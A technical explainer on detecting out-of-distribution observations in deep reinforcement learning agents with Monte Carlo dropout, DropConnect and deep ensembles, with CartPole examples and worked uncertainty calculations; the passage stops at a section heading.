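# Out-of-distribution detection in deep reinforcement learning with MC Dropout, MC DropConnect and deep ensembles

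## Trained agents, unfamiliar observations and uncertainty

Out-of-distribution detection in deep reinforcement learning means recognizing, while a trained agent is running, that its observations no longer resemble those it learned from. In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error, adjusting its behavior to collect more reward. In deep reinforcement learning, the agent's policy, which maps observations to actions, is a neural network. The network returns an output for any input, so the agent keeps acting in unfamiliar situations, and its actions alone don't show that anything has changed. *RAPT* (2026), a paper on monitoring humanoid robots, describes policies that keep acting confidently in situations outside those covered by their training.

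Monte Carlo dropout, Monte Carlo DropConnect and deep ensembles use the agent's own network to flag unfamiliar observations. Each method produces several predictions for the same observation, and disagreement among them suggests that the observation is unfamiliar. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021), in *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran all three methods on two small control tasks, and ran DropConnect and deep ensembles on a video game as well.

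### The basic terms, on CartPole

CartPole is a simulated balancing task and a common first exercise in the field. A cart moves along a track, carrying a hinged pole that falls over unless the cart keeps moving under it. At each step, fifty times per simulated second, the agent observes four numbers: the cart's position, its velocity, the pole's angle from vertical, and its angular velocity. The agent then pushes the cart left or right, using a rule called a policy to choose the action from the observation. Each step earns a reward of 1. An episode starts with the pole nearly upright and ends when the pole leans too far, the cart leaves the track, or the step limit is reached.

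Theorists describe such a task as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and a transition function P(s′ | s, a), the probability of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s. In CartPole the observation is the same as the state because the four numbers describe the state completely, whereas an observation from a camera or a noisy sensor differs from the state.

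The Q-value Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward an agent can expect from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. A reward k steps ahead is multiplied by γᵏ, where γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 per step, the Q-value would be 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 if the pole never fell, and about 9.6 if it fell after ten more rewards.

Three training algorithms recur in the experiments. DQN (deep Q-network) learns a Q-value for each of a small set of discrete actions and picks the action with the highest Q-value. DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) handles continuous actions, such as how much torque to apply. One network outputs the action and another estimates its Q-value. PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjusts action probabilities directly. It makes actions that did better than expected more likely and limits how much a single update can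 change the policy.

### What counts as unfamiliar

Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro define out-of-distribution (OOD) samples as observations that do not conform to the distribution of the training data. Observations that do conform are in-distribution. The definition carries over from image classification, where somebody else supplies the test images, whereas many of an agent's observations depend on its own actions. As Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew point out in *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), every action alters the next state and therefore the range of states the agent later visits.

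This makes the phrase "the training data" ambiguous. An agent that has mastered CartPole keeps the pole close to upright. It saw ten-degree leans at the end of many early episodes, but hardly ever after its policy became good. Whether such a lean is in-distribution depends on whether one counts everything the agent ever observed or only what the finished policy observes. DQN learns from a store of recent experience, so the early observations may have dropped out of its data long before training ended.

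Researchers have not settled on one definition of "out-of-distribution" in reinforcement learning. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023) reserve the term for severe disturbances of the MDP that change how the system works, which excludes a corrupted sensor. In *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025) apply it to transitions whose probability differs between training and deployment. They also distinguish between an agent that reaches a state it rarely met in training and an agent that runs in an environment whose transition function has changed. In *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) use the widest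 definition, which covers any departure from the training setup anywhere in the loop between agent and environment, including a motor that executes a different action from the one commanded.

For methods that evaluate one observation at a time, it works best to call an observation in-distribution if it resembles the agent's training data and OOD if it does not. In experiments, researchers usually label observations by environment instead. They alter the simulator and mark every observation from the altered version as OOD, even those that resemble the training data. Many of the ways the three methods can fail stem from the difference between these two definitions.

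### Changes in the senses and changes in the world

Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, classify changes by the part of the MDP they affect. A sensory change alters the agent's observations but not how the environment behaves; the usual example is noise on a camera image. A dynamics change, which they call a semantic anomaly, alters the transition function, as stronger gravity does. Danesh and Fern (2021) had already made much the same distinction in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, and *DEEDEE* (2025), a paper on a lightweight detector, also uses it. Both changes can occur together, and Nasvytis and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car in a hailstorm, where ice degrades the camera image and makes the road slippery.

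The two are harder to separate in a running agent than their definitions suggest. Suppose CartPole's angle sensor reads two degrees too far to the right. The agent then tends to hold the pole two degrees to the left of true vertical. A pole leaning left stays up only while the cart accelerates left, so the cart drifts toward the end of the track. The agent therefore reaches real positions it seldom visited in training, even though the physics has not changed.

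An unfamiliar observation also doesn't necessarily lead to failure. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024), in *Can you trust your Agent?*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a box and carry it to a target. With the kind of box it had trained on, the arm failed in 1 of 100 episodes. With a box twenty times heavier, it still succeeded in 82 of 100. An alarm during those 82 episodes would have correctly detected an unfamiliar box, but it would have been wrong as a prediction of failure. Success is a coarse measure here, since the arm dropped the heavy box from more than ten centimeters in 30 episodes and only 18 episodes ended in failure, so at least 12 of the successes included such a drop. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro evaluated their detectors on altered environments in which the trained agent failed, so their results show little about harmless novelty.

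### A pole four times longer

The ensemble reached its best score on one of those altered environments, CartPole with the simulator's length setting raised from 0.5 to 2. Everything else, including the masses, gravity and strength of the push, stays the same. A single step shows how this change affects the observations.

When the cart is still and the pole is upright, the observation is (0, 0, 0, 0). If the agent then pushes right, the simulator's equations of motion give the cart a velocity of about 0.20 meters per second after one step, with either pole. The cart moves out from under the pole, which tips left at about 0.29 radians per second if it is the default pole and about 0.07 if it is the long one. Position and angle have not yet changed, so the next observation is (0, 0.20, 0, −0.29) in the training environment and (0, 0.20, 0, −0.07) in the altered one.

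The observation (0, 0.20, 0, −0.07) also occurs in ordinary CartPole, when the cart is already rolling gently under a nearly steady pole. Only the change from one observation to the next is unusual, and a Q-network that receives only the current observation cannot detect it. Prashant and colleagues describe the general case, in which the value estimate is confident but the transition is improbable given the agent's training. A detector that uses only the value estimate therefore classifies the transition as normal. Detectors that model transitions directly exist largely for this reason.

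Individual readings can still become unusual later in the episode. Each push turns the longer pole more slowly than it turned the pole in training, so the policy's corrections no longer suit it, and the cart may wander to positions and speeds that the trained agent rarely reached. Whether this happens depends on the policy. A longer pole also falls more slowly, and an agent that happened to cope with it might keep all four readings within their familiar ranges for the whole episode.

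### Two kinds of uncertainty, and a score

Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, so more data reduces it, while aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the environment and remains however much data there is. CartPole's physics is deterministic, so the same push in the same state always gives the same next state. Random gusts of wind across the track would add aleatoric uncertainty, because the same push would then have different results. An agent that has seldom been near the end of the track has epistemic uncertainty about the value of its pushes there, and a few hundred more visits would teach it that value.

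The distinction matters for OOD detection because only epistemic uncertainty is a sign of unfamiliarity. A gusty stretch of track that the agent has crossed ten thousand times is uncertain and entirely familiar. (Prashant and colleagues disagree in part. They count states with highly random outcomes as OOD too, on the ground that a policy is unreliable there.)

The two parts separate neatly on paper. Let w stand for one setting of a network's weights that is compatible with the training data, and suppose that under w the network predicts a mean μ_w(x) and a noise variance σ²_w(x) for observation x. The total variance of the prediction is then

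E_w[σ²_w(x)] + Var_w[μ_w(x)].

The average noise E_w[σ²_w(x)] is the aleatoric part. The variance of the means from one weight setting to another, Var_w[μ_w(x)], is the epistemic part. Nobody can compute it over all plausible weight settings of a deep network, so the three methods take a handful of predictions ŷ₁, …, ŷ_T, each from a different version of the network, and calculate their variance:

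spread² = (1/T) Σ ŷ_t² − ((1/T) Σ ŷ_t)².

The spread is the standard deviation of the predictions, or in some papers their variance. Five Q-value predictions of 60, 61, 59, 60 and 60 have a standard deviation of about 0.6. Predictions of 20, 75, 48, 90 and 33 have a standard deviation of about 26.

A number of this kind is a score, and a detector also needs a threshold h, so that it raises an alarm at time t when the score S_t reaches h. Since nobody knows what the unfamiliar observations will look like, it is natural to set h from familiar ones. In the robot-arm study, Haider and colleagues set it so that 99% of held-out observations from the training environment scored below it. Even if that proportion holds exactly for later familiar observations, 1% of them will set off a false alarm, or about five in an episode of 500 steps. A lower threshold detects more unfamiliar observations but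 also raises more false alarms. The response to an alarm, such as stopping, switching to a cautious backup controller or calling a human supervisor, is a separate design decision.

### The four assumptions

Between "the environment has changed" and "the spread gives an alarm" lie four assumptions, which all three methods share:

1. A changed environment yields observations unlike the training data.
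2. Epistemic uncertainty is higher where training data were scarce.
3. The spread that the method computes tracks epistemic uncertainty.
4. The spread separates familiar from unfamiliar observations well enough for a single threshold to work.

As the long pole example showed, a changed environment can still produce ordinary observations. A sensor stuck at a plausible value would do the same, as would some kinds of noise. Nasvytis and colleagues point out that a smudge on a camera lens produces the same systematic error in every frame, whereas most benchmarks inject errors that are independent from step to step. If an agent is trained with independent sensor noise and then encounters noise of the same size that persists over time, each reading on its own looks the same as in training. Improving the uncertainty estimate does not help in such a case, because a single observation contains no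 evidence of the change.

The link between uncertainty and scarce data has a theoretical pedigree. Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, build their method on the relation

σ_epis(x) ∝ 1/p(x),

where p(x) is the density of the training data around observation x: halve the density and the uncertainty roughly doubles. They take it from a 1996 thesis by Cazhaow Qazaz, who derived it as an approximation for generalized linear regression models and multi-layer neural networks, and who credited the original conjecture to Christopher Bishop. The exact power matters less than it may seem. When one estimates an average from n noisy measurements, the variance falls as 1/n and the standard deviation only as 1/√n, but both fall, and a detector needs only the ordering to hold.

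In reinforcement learning, uncertainty is not always lower for familiar observations than for unfamiliar ones. A DQN learns its Q-values partly from its own estimates for later states, so uncertainty about a rare state can spread to the common states that lead to it. Prashant and colleagues describe this situation, in which a perfectly familiar transition has a highly uncertain value. A network can also forget what it learned about a state as training continues, so plentiful data in the past does not guarantee low uncertainty now. Uncertainty can also be low in places the agent has hardly visited, if a simple regularity covers the whole range of observations and the network can learn it from a few examples.

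Even if epistemic uncertainty behaves as hoped, the spread of a few predictions is only an estimate of it. Ian Osband and colleagues have objected that basic Monte Carlo dropout injects noise at a fixed rate, so the disagreement between versions of the network need not shrink as data accumulate. Several networks with the same architecture and training data may extrapolate in the same wrong direction, and so agree closely about an observation their training gave them no basis to judge. The spread also depends on the scale of the Q-values. A disagreement of 5% is 5 points on a Q-value of 100 but half a point on a Q-value of 10, so the spread may partly reflect how well the agent is doing.

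Finally, even if the spread is higher on average for unfamiliar observations, it may be useless for raising alarms because the two sets of scores overlap. One reason is that the scores for familiar observations can change during an episode. Mittag and colleagues note that the errors of learned models shift with the phase of an episode even when no fault is present. A threshold high enough to avoid false alarms when familiar scores peak can be above most of the unfamiliar scores. Unfamiliar observations can also have a lower spread than familiar ones. If a change in the environment quickly brings the pole to an angle from which no push can save it, the predictions of remaining reward may all be similarly low, so the spread falls just as the agent fails.

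## Monte Carlo dropout

Monte Carlo dropout makes several predictions with one network, switching off a different random part of it each time. It builds on dropout, a training technique that Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues introduced in 2012 to reduce overfitting. A network overfits when it fits the quirks of its training data and does worse on new data.

During training, dropout sets the output of each unit in a layer to zero with a fixed probability, called the dropout rate. It draws a new random pattern of zeros, called a mask, for every training example. Implementations commonly divide the kept outputs by q, the probability of keeping a unit, so that the next layer receives the same input on average as it would without dropout. Since any unit may be missing, no unit can rely on one particular other unit, and the network develops many overlapping ways of computing the same output. Engineers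 normally switch dropout off after training, and the full network then gives one prediction per observation.

### The detector, step by step

Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving dropout on after training and treating the variation between predictions as uncertainty. For a DQN agent, the procedure at each time step is:

1. Pass the observation x through the network T times with a new mask each time. Pass t gives a Q-value Q_t(x, a) for every action a.
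2. Average each action's Q-values over the passes, and choose the action a* with the highest average.
3. Compute the variance of the T Q-values for a*, using the formula for spread² from the previous section.
4. Raise an alarm if its square root, the spread, reaches the threshold h.

Gal and Ghahramani add 1/τ to the variance, where τ is the precision of the noise in the data. This term is the same for every observation, so it cannot change which observations score highest.

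Sedlmeier and colleagues used this variance on a Q-network, with a keep probability of 0.95 and ten passes. If the predictions are approximately normally distributed, a standard deviation estimated from ten passes is typically off by about 24%, compared with about 2% for 1,000 passes. The detector will therefore sometimes flag a familiar observation whose true spread is just below the threshold, because the sampled masks happen to give a high estimate. More passes take more computation but not necessarily more time, since a processor can run them in parallel.

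MC dropout requires an agent trained with dropout. If dropout is added only after training, the predictions come from a network that was not trained to work with units missing, and the theory behind the method no longer applies.

### The Bayesian reading

A Bayesian treats the network's weights ω as unknown quantities. A prior distribution describes which weights are plausible before any data arrive, and the data (inputs X, outputs Y) turn the prior into a posterior p(ω | X, Y). The prediction for a new input x then averages over all the weights that remain plausible:

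p(y | x, X, Y) = ∫ p(y | x, ω) p(ω | X, Y) dω.

Computing this posterior exactly is intractable for a deep network. Variational inference approximates the posterior with a simpler distribution, whose parameters it adjusts to make the two as close as possible. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two distributions match.

Gal and Ghahramani's idea was to use the distribution that dropout already produces. One draw from it is the trained network with one random mask applied. Bringing this distribution close to the posterior means minimizing

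−E_ω[log p(Y | X, ω)] + KL(dropout distribution ‖ prior).

The first term measures how badly the masked networks fit the data. Ordinary dropout training gives an unbiased estimate of it by sampling one random mask per training example. The second term is approximately a penalty on the squared weights, which is weight decay. Training a network with dropout and weight decay is therefore variational inference, and each of the T passes uses weights sampled from an approximate posterior.

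The argument has conditions. Dropout must come before every layer of weights, and the training loss must correspond to a probability model of the data, as squared error does to Gaussian noise. The weight decay λ also has to fit the rest of the model through the identity

τ = q l² / (2Nλ),

where N is the number of data points and l sets how strongly the prior holds the weights near zero. An agent trained with no weight decay at all would need either noise-free data or a prior that places no limit on the weights. And even when every condition holds, variational inference delivers the closest distribution in the chosen family, which may still be a long way from the posterior.

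*Variational Bayesian dropout* (Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani, 2018) describes a more basic mathematical problem. For a given set of trained weights, dropout can produce only finitely many networks, since each unit is either present or absent. A continuous posterior assigns zero probability to any finite set of weights, so the KL divergence between the dropout distribution and the posterior is infinite and cannot be minimized. In the chapter *Deep Insights* of his 2016 doctoral thesis, Gal had already suggested replacing the continuous prior with one over the finite set of numbers that a computer can represent, which makes the divergence finite. The detector can still be run despite this problem, but there is less reason to believe that the spread is epistemic uncertainty.

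Gal and Ghahramani mostly tested dropout on data similar to the training data. On ten standard regression datasets, dropout gave better predictive probabilities than two specialized Bayesian methods, but the test examples were random samples from the same datasets as the training examples. Such a test shows whether the uncertainty is about the right size on ordinary inputs, but provides little evidence about whether it is higher on unusual ones.

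### What the spread measures in a linear unit

A single linear unit is simple enough to work out by hand. It multiplies each input x_i by a weight w_i and adds the results. With dropout on its inputs, the output is

ŷ = Σ w_i x_i z_i / q,

where z_i is 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise. Each z_i has mean q, so the average output is Σ w_i x_i, as it would be without dropout. Each z_i has variance q(1 − q), and dividing by q divides the variance by q², which leaves (1 − q)/q. The z_i are independent, so their contributions to the variance add up:

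spread² = ((1 − q)/q) Σ w_i² x_i².

Take weights w = (2, −1) and keep probability q = 0.8, so that (1 − q)/q = 0.25.

| Observation x | Σ w_i² x_i² | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.1) | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| (1, 1) | 5 | 1.12 |
| (3, 3) | 45 | 3.35 |

With a threshold of 2, the detector flags (3, 3) but not the other two. It would do the same even if (3, 3) had appeared a million times in training and (0.1, 0.1) had never appeared, provided the weights were the same. The training data affect the spread only through the weights, and for given weights the spread measures the size of the input.

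Exact Bayesian inference is possible for a linear unit, so dropout's uncertainty estimate can be checked against the exact one. As an example, consider a unit trained on 100 examples that all have the input (1, 1), with noise of variance 1 and a standard normal prior on the weights. The posterior covariance of the weights is (XᵀX + I)⁻¹, where the rows of X are now the 100 inputs. The standard deviation of the prediction is then 0.10 at (1, 1) and 1.41 at (1, −1), which is not in the training data. Dropout gives both inputs the same standard deviation, whatever the weights, because its variance depends on the squares of the input values and so ignores their signs.

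A score that measures the size of an input can still appear to detect out-of-distribution inputs well on tasks where large inputs are unusual. CartPole is one such task, because a competent agent keeps all four state variables near zero.

### From one unit to a deep network

Deeper networks keep much of this behavior. The most common kind of hidden unit, the ReLU, outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. In a ReLU network without constant offsets, tripling the observation triples every Q-value under every mask, and therefore their spread. Offsets break the exact proportion, but they matter less as the input grows. Gal and Ghahramani saw the effect when they trained networks on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide and extrapolated beyond them. The uncertainty kept growing with distance from the data in networks with ReLU units, but stayed bounded in networks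 with tanh units, whose outputs level off between −1 and 1. Engineers usually choose the hidden unit for other reasons, but the choice helps determine whether a distant observation gets a high score.

Under the linear formula, the spread from dropout also depends on the scale of the Q-values. For example, if 64 units in the last hidden layer contribute equally to a Q-value of 100 and q = 0.95, applying the formula to that layer alone gives a spread of about 2.9. For a Q-value of 10 under the same conditions, the spread is about 0.29.

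Gaps in the middle of the training data are another weak point. In a network with one layer of ReLU hidden units and dropout on those units, the variance is

((1 − q)/q) Σ v_j² h_j(x)²,

where h_j(x) is the output of hidden unit j and v_j is its weight in the final sum. Each term is a convex function of x, meaning that its value at a point between two observations never exceeds the larger of its values at those observations. Their sum is convex as well. If an agent has trained on two separate clusters of observations, an unfamiliar observation on the line between them cannot score higher than both ends. Take two hidden units that output max(0, x) and max(0, −x), with weights of 1 and q = 0.8. The spread is 0.5 at x = 1 and at x = −1, and zero at x = 0, even if every training example was at 1 or −1. In a deep network the variance no longer has to be convex, but Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019),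 in *Pathologies of Factorised Gaussian and MC Dropout Posteriors in Bayesian Neural Networks*, report that deeper networks can show similar pathologies.

Training does supply one force in the right direction. With squared error and a target y, the expected loss over random masks is

E[(y − ŷ)²] = (y − E[ŷ])² + spread²,

so every training step penalizes spread at the observations in the training data, and only there. A linear unit can reduce the penalty only by shrinking its weights, which reduces the spread everywhere. A deep network has more freedom. It can arrange its hidden units so that different masks give similar answers on the training data, without giving similar answers elsewhere. This seems to me the best reason to expect dropout to detect anything, but it is not a guarantee, because nothing in the loss pushes the predictions apart on unfamiliar observations.

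### Does the spread shrink as data accumulate?

Osband objected in a 2016 paper on "the dangers of dropout" that the spread from dropout need not shrink as data accumulate. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) develops this objection by proving that duplicating the whole dataset leaves the dropout distribution unchanged. The average loss is the same over two copies of the data as over one, so training arrives at the same weights, and the masks still remove units at the same fixed rate.

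The spread of MC dropout's predictions can stay the same however much data the network sees. Consider a unit with a single weight w, an input that is always 1, a target that is always 10, and a keep probability of q = 0.8. The expected loss is (10 − w)² + 0.25w², which is smallest at w = 8. At that weight, the standard deviation of the predictions is 4, whether the unit was trained on one example or a million. Bayesian inference with a noise variance of 1 and a standard normal prior on w would give a standard deviation of 0.71 after one example and 0.001 after a million.

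Osband and colleagues' theorem assumes that the weight penalty does not depend on the amount of data, but in Gal and Ghahramani's derivation the penalty shrinks as 1/N. With the penalty corrected to w²/N, the spread here still grows with more data, from 2.2 after one example toward 4, because a weaker penalty allows a larger weight.

The objection arose from work on exploration, where an agent uses its uncertainty to decide what to try next. Gal and Ghahramani's own exploration experiment shows a hint of the same problem. Their simulated agent chose each action from a single random dropout pass. It reached an average reward of 1 within 25 batches of training, while an agent that explored by making occasional random moves took 175 batches. But the dropout agent stopped improving after about 1,000 batches, which they attributed to it still sampling random moves.

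The objection matters less for OOD detection, since a detector only has to rank inputs correctly, which doesn't require the spread to approach zero. Its threshold can also be set after training. Osband and colleagues call their theorem "somewhat contrived", and it covers only the case where every example is repeated the same number of times. If one observation becomes common while others stay rare, it makes up a larger share of the average loss, so training puts more weight on reducing the spread there. The theorem therefore does not rule out a useful ranking, but it removes one reason to expect one.

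### Concrete Dropout

The other reply is to let the dropout rate fall as data accumulate. In his thesis, Gal shows for a linear model that if the rate is optimized along with the weights, the best rate goes to zero and the approximate posterior shrinks to a single point as the amount of data goes to infinity. Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017) turned this into a practical method in *Concrete Dropout*. They accept the core of Osband's complaint, writing that with a fixed rate, a network can lower its epistemic uncertainty only by shrinking its weights, and it cannot shrink them far without fitting the data worse.

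Concrete Dropout learns a separate rate p = 1 − q for each layer. Up to constants, the part of the training objective that depends on a layer's rate and weights M is

data misfit + (1/N) [ (l²(1 − p)/2) ‖M‖² − K·H(p) ],

where K is the number of inputs to the layer and H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) is the entropy of the on-off choice. Entropy is greatest at p = 0.5, so the last term pulls the rate toward one half, and pulls harder in wide layers. The data misfit pulls the other way, since random masks make predictions worse. As N grows, the bracket counts for less and the rate falls.

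Gradient descent cannot adjust p through an ordinary mask, because a unit is either on or off and a tiny change in p usually changes nothing. Gal and colleagues therefore replace the on-off choice with a smooth approximation, the Concrete distribution that gives the method its name:

z̃ = sigmoid( (1/t) [ log p − log(1 − p) + log u − log(1 − u) ] ).

Here u is a random number between 0 and 1, t is a small constant such as 0.1, and z̃ is the degree to which the unit is switched off. With p = 0.1 and t = 0.1, a u of 0.5 gives a z̃ of almost 0, and a u of 0.95 gives 0.999. Only values of u close to 0.9 give an intermediate z̃. The mask therefore behaves almost like an ordinary one, but z̃ changes smoothly with p.

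When Gal and colleagues fitted networks to noisy points on a straight line, the learned dropout rates fell as intended, but slowly, from near 0.5 with 10 points to between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000. Osband and colleagues respond that Concrete Dropout improves the approximation in the limit but has no guarantee about how fast it converges or how far it is from exact Bayesian inference.

Tuning the dropout rate has limited value for detection. In the linear unit with fixed weights, moving q from 0.95 to 0.5 multiplies every spread by about 4.4, which requires a new threshold but leaves the ranking of observations unchanged. The rate can change the ranking only through its effect on training, through the hidden units, or through differences between layers.

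### Setting the rate in reinforcement learning

In supervised learning, a researcher can try several dropout rates and keep the one that predicts held-out data best. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Weighted Q-Learning* (2020) explains that this fails for an agent because the available samples, and the distribution that generates them, change as the policy improves. A rate that suits the early policy may not suit the final one. Gal and colleagues add that a proper search would require resetting the agent and retraining it on all the data after each new episode. *Which Model to Trust* (2021), a comparison of learned models for continuous control, gives the computing time of hand tuning and the changing amount of data as the two reasons that held back Monte Carlo dropout in reinforcement learning.

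Concrete Dropout removes the search for a dropout rate but still needs a value for N, the number of training examples. A DQN's replay buffer usually has a fixed capacity, so N can mean either the number of transitions in the buffer, which stops growing once the buffer is full, or the total number the agent has seen, many of which it has discarded.

Dropout can also distort a DQN's learning targets. The DQN trains Q(s, a) toward r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward r plus the discounted value of the best action a′ in the next state s′. If dropout is active when the agent computes this target, the target is random, and taking the maximum biases it upward. Suppose two actions are both worth 60 and dropout adds independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 3 to each estimate. The larger estimate is then about 61.7 on average, so the agent learns from an inflated value. A higher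 dropout rate makes the targets noisier, so the rate affects what the agent learns as well as how uncertain it appears.

Osband and colleagues identify a different problem, which would remain even with perfect Bayesian inference at each state. Suppose state s₁ always leads to s₂ without reward, and the agent is unsure of the value of s₂. It should be equally unsure of the value of s₁, apart from discounting. But if it fits the value of s₁ by squared error to independent samples of the value of s₂, the best fit is their average, with no uncertainty. This is a serious fault for exploration, because the agent gets no signal at s₁ that the next state is worth investigating. It may be harmless or even useful for OOD detection, because a detector should not flag s₁ if s₁ is familiar and only s₂ is strange.

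Gal and colleagues tested Concrete Dropout in reinforcement learning, on a cart with a hanging pendulum that the agent had to balance. The learned dropout rates and the uncertainty fell as the agent gathered episodes, and the reward matched that of an earlier version with a fixed rate of 0.1. Their network predicted the next state, so it trained on states the simulator had produced, whereas a Q-network trains partly on its own estimates. When Sedlmeier and colleagues used Concrete Dropout in a Q-network, expecting it to fix the non-concentration problem, the uncertainty did not decline over training.

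## Monte Carlo DropConnect

Monte Carlo DropConnect works like Monte Carlo dropout, except that it switches off individual weights instead of whole units. Wan, Zeiler and colleagues (2013), in *Regularization of Neural Networks using DropConnect*, introduced DropConnect to reduce overfitting in image classifiers, a year after dropout appeared. If a layer has inputs v and a matrix of weights W, its output with DropConnect is

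a((M ⊙ W)v),

where a is the activation function, such as the ReLU, M is a matrix of random ones and zeros with the same shape as W, and ⊙ multiplies the two matrices entry by entry. Each entry of M is 1 with probability q.

Dropout also masks weights, but it masks them a column at a time, because dropping a unit removes every weight from that unit to the next layer. DropConnect drops individual weights, so a unit can be left out of one output's sum and still contribute to another's. In a layer with 64 inputs and 64 outputs, dropout on the inputs draws 64 random bits, one per input, while DropConnect draws 4,096, one per weight.

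Neither DropConnect nor dropout is clearly better at reducing overfitting. On handwritten digits, Wan and colleagues measured a lower error rate for DropConnect than for dropout in a network with ReLU units (1.20% vs. 1.28%), but a higher one with sigmoid units (1.55% vs. 1.38%).

### Running it as a detector

A DropConnect detector follows the same steps as an MC dropout detector, but draws a new weight mask for each of the T passes. Wan and colleagues also sampled at test time, drawing 1,000 values for each unit, but they averaged the samples to improve the prediction, whereas a detector uses the variation among the samples.

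The main practical difference between DropConnect and dropout is in the code. Dropout multiplies a layer's outputs by a mask, so it works with any library's standard layers. DropConnect changes the weights inside the layer, and Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro note that this requires new layers.

Training large networks with DropConnect is difficult because each example in a batch needs its own weight mask. Wan and colleagues found that sharing one mask across a batch of 128 examples did not regularize the network enough. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, 128 masks take 8 gigabytes if each entry is stored as a 32-bit number. They reduced this to 256 megabytes by storing each entry as a single bit, and wrote their own GPU code to apply the masks quickly. Memory is much less of a problem for a small control network, since 128 masks for a 64-by-64 layer take 64 kilobytes at one bit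 per entry.

*Know Where To Drop Your Weights* (2020) proposes Select-DC, which saves computation by applying DropConnect to only a few layers. The layers before the first masked layer give the same output on every pass, so the network can compute that output once and reuse it. The spread of the predictions then leaves out uncertainty about the weights in the unmasked layers.

### Two Q-values at once

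For a single linear output, dropout on the inputs and DropConnect on the weights are the same method. Each input reaches the output through exactly one weight, so masking the input has the same effect as masking its weight. If the layer divides the kept weights by q, the variance is again ((1 − q)/q) Σ w_i² x_i², and the spread still measures the size of the input.

*SoftDropConnect (SDC)* (2022), a method for analyzing magnetic resonance images, multiplies each weight by a random factor instead of keeping or removing it. If the factor is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, for example, and the result is rescaled to preserve the average output, the variance of a linear output is (1/3) Σ w_i² x_i². This is the same variance as ordinary DropConnect gives when it keeps each weight with probability q = 0.75.

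Dropout and DropConnect differ when a layer has two outputs, such as the Q-values of two actions. Dropout uses one mask for both, so if it removes an input, both Q-values lose that input's contribution. DropConnect draws a separate mask for each output, so the errors in the two Q-values are uncorrelated.

Suppose the two actions have weights (2, −1) and (2, 1), the input is (1, 1) and q = 0.8. Without a mask, the Q-values are 1 and 3.

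| | Dropout | DropConnect |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of each Q-value | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Covariance of the two | 0.75 | 0 |
| Variance of the gap between them | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Variance of their average | 1.0 | 0.625 |

The first input adds 2 to both Q-values. When dropout removes this input, both Q-values fall by 2 and the gap between them stays the same, so only the second input makes the gap vary. DropConnect can remove the first input's contribution from one Q-value and leave it in the other, which changes the gap. Counting over the possible masks, the worse action never has the higher Q-value under dropout, though the two actions tie in 20% of passes. Under DropConnect, the worse action has the higher Q-value in about 6% of passes.

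For weights w and u, the variance of the gap is ((1 − q)/q) Σ (w_i − u_i)² x_i² under dropout and ((1 − q)/q) Σ (w_i² + u_i²) x_i² under DropConnect. Dropout therefore gives a smaller variance than DropConnect when the two actions weight the inputs in similar ways, and a larger variance when they weight them in opposite ways. With weights (2, −1) and (−2, 1), the variance would be 5.0 under dropout and still 2.5 under DropConnect.

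The two actions can plausibly have similar output weights on a task like CartPole, where a good agent can usually correct a bad push with the next one, so its Q-values for left and right should be close. For example, the Q-values might be 100 and 98, each the sum of equal contributions from 64 hidden units, with q = 0.95 and masks in the last layer only. The standard deviation of the gap is then about 0.06 under dropout and 4.0 under DropConnect. With DropConnect, the second-best action would have the higher Q-value in roughly 31% of passes, although the agent may have trained on that observation thousands of times.

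The correlation between actions affects a detector only if its score compares actions within a pass. The spread of the chosen action's Q-value does not depend on the correlation. Neither does the policy score that Bykovets, Metz and colleagues (2022) use for PPO agents in *How to Enable Uncertainty Estimation in Proximal Policy Optimization*, which computes a standard deviation for each action separately and averages them. In the example, both methods would score 1.12. The correlation does affect a score based on the gap between the best two actions, or on how often the passes disagree about which action is best. It also affects exploration. The dropout agent that Gal and Ghahramani built chose the action with the highest Q-value in a single random pass, and with a shared mask, errors common to all actions do not change that choice.

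Neither pattern of correlation is right in general. Exact Bayesian inference for two linear outputs with independent priors and independent noise gives uncorrelated errors, as DropConnect does. But the Q-values of a deep network share hidden units, so a unit that responds badly to an unfamiliar observation distorts all of them together. DropConnect reproduces some of this correlation when it also masks earlier layers, because removing one of a hidden unit's input weights affects every Q-value that uses that unit.

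Dropout and DropConnect also differ for a single Q-value when earlier layers are masked. For example, a network might have 64 linear hidden units that each compute 2x₁ − x₂, and an output that averages them. With the input (1, 1) and q = 0.8, dropout on the inputs shifts all 64 units together, and the output's standard deviation is 1.12. DropConnect gives each unit its own mask, so the errors partly cancel and the standard deviation falls to 0.14. Real hidden units are not copies of one another, so the reduction would usually be smaller, but the same drop rate can still produce very different amounts of noise in the two methods.

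### The evidence from image classification

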